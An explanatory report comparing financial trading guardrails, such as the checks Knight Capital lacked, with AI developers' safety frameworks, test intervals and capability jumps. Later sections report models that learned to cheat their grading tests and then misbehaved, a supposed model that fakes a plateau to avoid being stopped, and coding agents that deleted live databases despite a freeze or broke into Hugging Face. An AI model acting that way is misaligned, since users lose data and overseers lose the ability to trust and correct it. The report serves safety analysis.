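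Starting at 8:01, before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. But their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, gave no automatic alarm, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers start Power Peg too.

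The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At their average growth rate of about $2.5 million a second, the unwanted positions would have passed the limit within the first second.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, required this connection. Brokers must have controls that stop orders before they reach the market if the orders would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if they look like errors or duplicates. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The SEC found that Knight had broken all of these requirements, and Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

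### Reacting to a move and capping it beforehand

Knight's monitoring tool and a market-wide halt share a weakness: both respond to something that has already happened. If a position grows at a steady speed, then

final position = position at the alarm + speed × reaction delay

Knight's positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average. If an alarm had sounded at $2 million and staff had switched off the router one minute later, Knight would still have held about $150 million of unwanted positions, far less than $6.65 billion but 75 times the limit. A check before each order prevents this overshoot because the router cannot send an order that would exceed the limit, no matter how fast the software runs or whether anyone is watching.

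The check has to include orders that an exchange has not yet filled. Knight's limits for some of its trading groups left these out, so a fast program could have sent many more orders before the first ones counted toward the limit. The cap also limits losses more reliably on purchases than on short sales. Someone who holds $2 million of shares can lose at most $2 million, but the loss on a short position keeps growing as the price rises, as the issuers of short products found with AMD and Moderna.

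A limit on the price of each trade does not cap losses in this way. For the overnight trading that American exchanges planned to start on 6 December 2026, the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) requires trading venues to prevent trades more than about 20% above or below recent prices, but does not require an automatic halt. This protects people from trading at absurd prices when few others are trading. But if bad news cuts the value of a share by 30% overnight, its owner will probably find no buyer within the permitted range. The rule ends at 4:00 each morning, partly so that prices can react freely to company announcements made before the market opens.

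A lower limit on position size stops more errors but also blocks more genuine orders. A broker as large as Knight needs a high overall limit to serve its customers, so errors below that limit get through. The check must also come after the step where an error can occur. Knight had controls on orders entering its router, but the router itself created the bad orders. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it had fixed only that particular problem.

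A limit within one firm also doesn't prevent many firms from trading in the same direction. In 1987, every portfolio insurer could have stayed within its own limit while their combined sales still overwhelmed the buyers. And a limit on new orders doesn't protect an investor who already holds more than they can afford to lose. In CPPI, the equivalent of the check Knight lacked is a multiplier of 1, which limits the initial purchase of shares to the size of the cushion.

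## AI developers' safety frameworks and the assumption of gradual progress

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, have each published a safety framework that sets out when the company will add protections to its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Each framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for these capabilities at intervals and is supposed to have stronger safeguards ready before a model acquires one. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights, the files that a thief would need to run a copy.

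This resembles portfolio insurance more than the order check that Knight Capital lacked. The company keeps building more capable models and adds protection as they approach the threshold, so the plan works only if a test gives enough warning. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of the policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level.

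### When the companies test

The early frameworks tied their tests to effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Doubling the computing power, or finding a method that needs half as much, doubles effective compute.

| Framework | When the company tests or reports | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6× in effective compute |
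| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every 2× in effective compute, or after a major breakthrough in methods | No number |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6× in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Early-warning tests, no number |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Every 4×, or after 6 months of other improvements | No number |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regularly, with no fixed interval | An alert level that the company may move if progress speeds up |
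| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before deployments that might reach a threshold | No number |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A risk report every 3 to 6 months | No number |

Anthropic's first margin meant that its tests should give warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger was expected. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush. In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict a margin with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk minimal, since capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

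Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The stated reason is that if one company paused and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Between regular risk reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any internal model that it finds significantly riskier than those it has already analysed publicly. The deadline is 30 days after that finding, so a slow assessment delays the deadline too.

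Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, the computing power spent on each answer, or the model's tools and permissions. They also agree to include safety margins that cover improvements made after the assessment and the possibility that tests underestimate the model. The companies choose the numbers themselves.

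### Approximate continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind thinks this approach can work. The paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. If so, a company can extrapolate from today's models and prepare for the next few steps up in scale. For instance, it could strengthen the isolated environments in which it runs its models before any of them can copy itself out.

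The assumption allows for some surprises. Shah and colleagues accept sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model should not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Surprises should be rare enough that the company has the resources to deal with each one. They should also be confined to a narrow skill, because a plan to cause serious harm usually needs several skills, and the model's weakness in the others would still limit it.

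If progress is less predictable than this, the safety margins have to be wider. A company can respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but Shah and colleagues think this would be too expensive as a general strategy. If anything could appear at any time, they think adequate protection would be economically impossible.

Approximate continuity doesn't limit how much can change in a month. If AI systems take over AI research, the research effort grows enormously, and capabilities could rise very fast in calendar time while still rising smoothly relative to that effort. In financial terms, Shah and colleagues assume that there are no large jumps, but they leave open how fast prices may move between trades. Balder and colleagues' CPPI portfolios fell below their floors without any price jumps because the manager traded only once a month. Shah and colleagues propose having AI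 do much of the safety work, so that it speeds up too. That could work if AI is as good at safety research as it is at making models more capable, and if the people in charge can check the results quickly enough.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the assumption of gradual progress "scary as all hell" in *On Google's Safety Plan*. Mowshowitz thinks some advances have already been fairly abrupt, from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and expects bigger ones once AI helps to build AI. Google's paper gives no numbers for "too large" or "too frequent", so it is hard to tell how abrupt progress could be before the plan failed. Mowshowitz accepts planning mainly for gradual progress but wants a second plan, agreed in advance, for a sudden jump. It would name someone who can stop the work and set out what happens next. Otherwise the company would have to make those decisions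 in a hurry and under great pressure to carry on.

Mowshowitz also doubts that smooth growth in capabilities means smooth growth in harm. A small improvement may let a model carry a strategy through to the end for the first time. Shah and colleagues regard such threshold effects as the most compelling argument against their assumption, though they think a large jump unlikely. The objection would matter even if the assumption were correct, because a company that tracks a smoothly rising score still has to know at which score the harm begins.

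### How wide the margin has to be

Suppose that a capability doubles every *d* months and that the company tests for it every *i* months. Between two tests it grows by a factor of

2^(i/d)

A model can pass one test just below the alarm level and grow for the whole interval before the next. With tests every six months and a doubling time of four months, it grows by 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times. The alarm level therefore has to be at most 1/2.8 of the level at which harm begins. This only ensures that the company finds out in time. If it then needs *r* months to put safeguards in place, the margin must be

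2^((i + r)/d)

and two months of preparation raise it from 2.8 to 4.

The best-known doubling time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and since 2023 it has doubled closer to every four.

More recent measurements suggest a faster pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results of METR staff who spent the late summer and autumn of 2026 at Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. If growth in the time horizon has sped up by the same factor, its doubling time has dropped from four months to about 2.1.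 This conversion is rough because the index and the time horizon measure different things. The table gives the margins needed, excluding preparation time.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2.1 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 7.2 |

At the fastest pace, a company that tests every six months needs a margin of about seven, and testing every three months cuts this to less than three. But METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the margin for six-monthly tests could be anywhere from 4.8 to 18. Choosing the margin, like choosing the multiplier in a CPPI product, means guessing the largest move that could happen before the next chance to act.

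The same calculation can be done in effective compute, using an illustration in Anthropic's current policy in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if progress goes twice as fast. At the slower rate, the sixfold margin of 2023 would last 9.8 months. Testing every three months would leave at least 6.8 months to prepare safeguards, and testing every six months would leave at least 3.8. At the faster rate, the margin would last only 4.9 months, so a test every six months could come too late. A test after every fourfold increase would come in time, after 3.8 months, but would leave the company just over a month to prepare. A compute trigger makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up, but it doesn't help the company prepare safeguards any faster.

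The starting level is less certain than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the task times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in a doubling time of four months could raise the six-month margin from 2.8 to at most 3.2. If the measured level is also too low by a factor of 2.3, the two errors multiply, and a company that wants to be safe needs a margin of about 7.3, even at the old pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

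In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that these trends exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. When a model has to succeed 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

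If harm depends on long, messy tasks of the kind people do at work, Naam's figures are more relevant, and a smaller margin would be enough. But those figures cover only a few months, and some dangerous tasks are more like benchmark tasks. Finding a flaw in software, for example, is well defined and easy to check. It seems safer to set the interval by the faster measure, since unnecessary tests do far less harm than a late one.

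### Improvements that compute triggers miss

A company can make a finished model much more capable without training a bigger one, by fine-tuning it, giving it better tools, or letting it use more computing power on each answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts and a correct solution is easy to recognise. Allowing 20 attempts raises the chance of success from 10% to 88% (1 − 0.9^20), but a trigger based on training compute would not detect the increase.

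Such gains can be large compared with the margins in the frameworks. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved results on the relevant benchmarks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A typical enhancement would therefore improve results more than the fourfold increase in compute that triggered a test at Anthropic, and the best would use up the entire sixfold margin.

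This is why the early frameworks also called for tests at fixed times. But the tests have to use the best available methods. In a review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the risk that it had seriously underrated its models was low.

Shah and colleagues are more worried about improvements that outsiders discover. A developer chooses when to introduce its own techniques and can test them first. If someone else finds a method that works through the ordinary public interface, every user of a released model may suddenly have capabilities that nobody has tested for safety. Shah and colleagues call this "potentially destabilizing". This comes close to a true jump because the developer has no chance to respond beforehand, and testing more often wouldn't help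 much. The developer could keep a wider margin from the start, or make sure it can quickly restrict a model already in use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, some developers have let outside evaluators work inside the company, which could help independent people notice changes in a model sooner. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, each with an agreed scope.

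According to Bot Mutiny, METR's first such assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

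These figures matter because, under one threshold in Anthropic's policy, the company will treat its models as having reached the level of automated AI research if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would otherwise be and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. METR's central estimate is very close to a doubling, and its range extends well above and below that. The policy also compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI made a significant contribution, so whether the threshold has been met depends on the baseline. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of the threshold but found that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

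A threshold defined by the rate of progress has a built-in delay, because nobody can measure a new rate until it has lasted for a while. METR's assessment, which compared a year of progress with the period before it, took eleven weeks. In that time, a capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 1.6, and one that doubles every 2.1 months grows by a factor of about 2.3. But evaluators on site can raise concerns with the company before they publish, so someone may act well before the public finds out.

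Outsiders also have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore learn more than they would from a company's own report, but other researchers cannot check how METR reached its estimate.

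### A wait before a model helps to build the next

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed a rule that would bar companies, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

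Anthropic has adopted a shorter version, a 14-day wait, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved staff to security work. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

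In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the effect of the wait using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

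In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the group's own model to estimate delays to earlier milestones. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. Both sets of results come from the same group's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one, and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate, since even over six further generations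 of models they would add up to only 84 days.

Besides postponing superintelligence, a wait gives the company time to test a model before the model can influence its successors, so it should also be judged by whether it is long enough for the tests. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would fit into a wait of 90 days, but not one of 60 or 14. However, METR was measuring the pace of research across a company, and testing a single model may take less time. The six-week training delay also looks more useful by this standard, since Anthropic's staff used it to fix security problems.

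Amodei's version lets the company use the new model internally for other work during the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. The company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and for a fixed number of days afterwards it could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many copies work together, take longer to find.

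The stricter rule would also stop a company from avoiding the wait through a series of small upgrades, because it would apply as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. However, the company could keep training the model during the wait and may end up with a better version than the one it has just tested. If the improvement were large enough, that version would need its own wait.

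## Whether AI capabilities and behaviour change in jumps

Periodic tests protect people only if at least one test falls between the point where a model is harmless and the point where it is dangerous. Researchers have debated since 2022 whether progress in language models is gradual enough for that. The answer depends a good deal on whether they measure the score on a single task, an average over many tasks, or the behaviour of one model during its training.

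### Emergent abilities and how tests are scored

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, and the score rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

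The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design was at fault. But Google's PaLM, with much the same design and about three times as many parameters, later did better than guessing.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the suddenness comes from the scoring. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One rule gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

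The effect of exact matching is easy to calculate. If a task has L steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of complete success = p^L

average number of wrong steps = L(1 − p)

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Reliability of each step | Wrong steps, on average | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
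| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

As a model improves, the number of wrong steps falls steadily, but the chance of getting every step right stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate this jump. If each problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 50% of the time, a test with 100 problems has a 91% chance of recording no successes, so the model seems unable to do the task.

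Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by rescoring GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a fully correct answer, the sudden rise became smooth. With many more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance when only fully correct answers counted. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks just by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

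Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that exact matching can hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that small models already gave the correct answer a higher probability while their scores were still close to random. But this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

### When only complete success counts

The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for an AI guardrail. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, all of which must work. With a model that is 80% reliable at each step, the attack succeeds about once in nine attempts. With a model that is 99% reliable, it succeeds about nine times in ten. Shah and colleagues, whose safety plan for Google DeepMind relies on gradual progress, concede that "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric". They also suspect that smooth measures are partly chosen in hindsight,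 because researchers may look for one only after the all-or-nothing score has surprised them.

A company that knows the steps in advance can get more warning by measuring the reliability of each step and calculating how close the whole attack is to working. This matters most for long tasks. An attack with 50 steps succeeds 0.5% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and 61% of the time if each is 99% reliable, so a company that counted only completed attacks would get hardly any warning. The formula is only a rough guide because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, errors are not really independent. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts.

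### Sudden changes that smoother scoring does not remove

Some later experiments found abrupt changes even with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models partway through training on two broad sets of exam questions. Both the number of correct answers and the probability that the model gave to the correct option began to improve only after the model's error in predicting its training text had dropped below a certain level. Developers can anticipate the change by tracking this error, at least if they know where that level lies, which makes the finding less alarming.

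*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had learned addition from different random seeds, which set the starting point of training. When tested on problems of other lengths, the models fell into two clusters, and the clusters remained when a continuous measure of error replaced exact matching. An average can hide this pattern. If the share of successful training runs rises smoothly from 10% to 90% as models grow, the average score rises smoothly too, although each model either has the ability or lacks it. A company that trains only one very large model will get one of those two outcomes rather than the average.

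*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at all below a minimum number of layers. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up under changes to the scoring, the prompt and the selection of test items, and if researchers can find a mechanism. By that standard, there is decent evidence of real jumps in a few narrow skills, mostly in small models or artificial tasks, but much less evidence of jumps in broad abilities in large models.

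### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

One of the fastest recent rises in scores was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions that the ARC Prize foundation launched on 25 March 2026. People can solve all the games, but the leading models scored under 1% at launch. By November two models had scored 70% and 79%. These figures fit either a jump or fast growth, so we need the scores in between to tell which it was. The early OpenAI scores below come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the next two from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November ones from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

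| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% |
| May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| Between July and November | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 79% |

So models did not go from failure to mastery in one jump. But someone who tested the best public model only at launch and six months later would have seen the score rise from under 1% to at least 30%.

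ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change". That fits OpenAI's own models, whose ARC-AGI-3 scores went from 7.8% to 62.7%, better than it fits the industry, because Anthropic had already reached 30%. Even for OpenAI, whether the change looks like a jump depends on the scale. Converting the scores to odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) makes the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% a factor of 20 and the earlier rise from 0.4% to 7.8% a factor of 21. The earlier rise attracted less notice because both scores were low. The odds are only another way of plotting the scores, because ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people.

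The test setup also made a large difference. OpenAI found that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair.

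GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged even more widely. On the standard setup, it scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 62.7% with the maximum. With OpenAI's preferred settings, it scored 99.9%. An evaluator who chose the wrong settings would have reported a weak model, and the first customer to choose better ones would have seen an apparent jump in capability.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example closer to the dangers that guardrails address. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type. When Project Naptime built better software around the same model, the model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower limit on what a model can do but cannot establish an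 upper limit.

### Abrupt changes in behaviour during training

A model can also become more dangerous if its behaviour changes. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in response to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between good and bad behaviour later in 2025. If such a transition has a recognisable internal sign, a developer could watch for that sign and stop the training.

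Rao and colleagues looked for the sign in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on risky answers to 6,000 financial questions, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again, for about 700 steps each time. At intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another AI model rate each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

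The misalignment was real and appeared quickly. To look for an internal transition, Rao and colleagues compared the direction the trained weights had moved over the last five steps with their direction over the next five. The direction turned sharply at about step 200, but the turn did not match any change in behaviour and did not recur in the later phases.

Another apparent jump came from a flaw in the data. Training on 40 safe examples, or five training steps, seemed to realign the model, and training on the risky answers afterwards could not misalign it again. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the risky answers could misalign the model again.

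These results weaken the case for a reliable internal warning sign, but they don't rule out abrupt changes in behaviour. Rao and colleagues used one base model and mainly one dataset. Their cut-offs at 30 and 50 could also make a gradual change look sudden, the problem Schaeffer and colleagues identified in tests of ability.

Anthropic had found that models that learned to cheat on the tests grading them went on to misbehave in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes work at the UK AI Security Institute that trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems whose tests could be cheated. When the prompt described the tricks, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In another version, the models learned about the tricks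 from invented documents. Two runs of the smallest model in that version, differing only in their random seed, misbehaved 65% and 39% of the time in a test of whether the model would frame a colleague.

Golechha and colleagues tracked misalignment throughout training in only one run. In the others they tested a single version of the model, from just after the cheating had peaked, so most of their results cannot show how suddenly the misalignment appeared. The difference between seeds still matters, because a company can't rely on one training run to predict how the next will behave.

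### The evidence for gradual progress

Shah and colleagues base their assumption of gradual progress partly on the history of technology. When thousands of people are trying to improve something, they usually divide the work into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one problem rarely improves the overall result much, because the others become bottlenecks. Grace and colleagues searched for exceptions and found several advances that were worth more than a century of earlier progress, but these were rare.

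Shah and colleagues also cite forecasts of AI performance. Owen extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks to models with ten times the computing power and was off by at most 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average performance on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. On individual tasks, most reported jumps were no larger than 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where performance rose from chance to above 90% in one step. In the two they describe, computing power had grown about tenfold or more.

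This is good evidence about averages, though nearly all of it dates from 2024 or earlier. Averages are steadier than their parts. A share index hardly ever moves by 20% in a day, but Moderna's shares rose 177% in a single day. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that results on a single task are often unpredictable even when the overall score is predictable, and some dangerous abilities are probably more like single tasks than averages. An error of 20 points could also mean that a model crosses a threshold one generation earlier than its developer expected.

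The latest trend data point to acceleration, with no clear break. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models shows a steeper slope, but its combined index is poorly suited to detecting a jump in any single benchmark.

AI companies test for simpler "precursor" abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that these tests will give companies the warning they count on. The dangerous abilities may follow the precursors before the next test, or a single improvement may produce both at once. Better software around a model, as in Project Naptime, could be such an improvement. Barnett and Thiergart do not estimate how often the warning would fail.

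### Who gets to see the steps in between

Steady growth in a capability can look like a jump to the public, which sees only the models that companies release. If a capability doubles every four months and a company withholds its models for a year before releasing the newest, the public sees an eightfold increase. With a doubling time of 2.1 months, the increase would be more than fiftyfold. Employees who tested every version during that year would see steady growth.

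Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The companies therefore probably already know of capabilities well beyond those that the public ARC-AGI-3 scores show.

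Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it but may make the company slower to notice what the model can do. Shah and colleagues expect users to discover abilities that a developer has missed, and an internal model has far fewer users. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned model could cause harm during its training or internal use, before anyone has run the final tests.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Continuity Assumptions*, distinguishes a break in a curve from a very steep stretch. A steep stretch still includes intermediate systems, such as a model that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Developers can catch that model, learn from it and try again. They can also see the curve getting steeper and slow down or stop. After a break, they would face competent deception without having seen clumsy attempts first. Kulveit thinks people's views on this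 are hard to shift because they come more from a lifetime of mathematical habits than from particular observations.

Like Shah and colleagues, Kulveit distinguishes progress over calendar time from progress relative to the effort spent. This distinction helps a developer who controls the training, because the developer can pause it, but not people outside the company, who can only track progress over calendar time.

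Several readers replied that continuous change is no better than a jump if it is fast enough. One imagined a new algorithm that takes a model from nothing to the level of a small child in 24 hours, and to superintelligence in the next 24. Kulveit answered that the developer would still be choosing to continue past human level, and could stop if it had fast enough oversight. Another reader objected that a misaligned model might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level, so that nobody would see a reason to stop. A third drew the line where change happens faster than people can observe it, decide what to do and act.

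The third reader's test is the most useful for guardrails because it compares how fast the change happens with the reaction delay. Kulveit is right that a continuous rise gives a developer more chances to respond than a true break. But the developer can use them only if it measures the model often enough during training, the model can't easily fake the measurements, and someone has the authority to stop the run before the next measurement is due.

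## Incidents in which AI agents acted before anyone could respond

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, so it can run commands and change files by itself. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents deleted two live databases, and hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The people involved published enough dates and times to estimate how long anyone had to react. Times for Hugging Face and OpenAI are in UTC.

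| Incident | Harm began | Someone noticed | Harm stopped | What people could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 17 July 2025, hour unknown | By the next day | Deletion already complete | The database came back |
| PocketOS | 24 April 2026, afternoon | By the next day | Deletion complete after 9 seconds | Service returned after about 30 hours, with some data missing |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026, 04:38 | Probably 13 July | 13 July, about 14:14 | New passwords and rebuilt machines, but the agents had copied private data |

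### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted the live database even though, according to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin's post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, dates the deletion to the end of 17 July.

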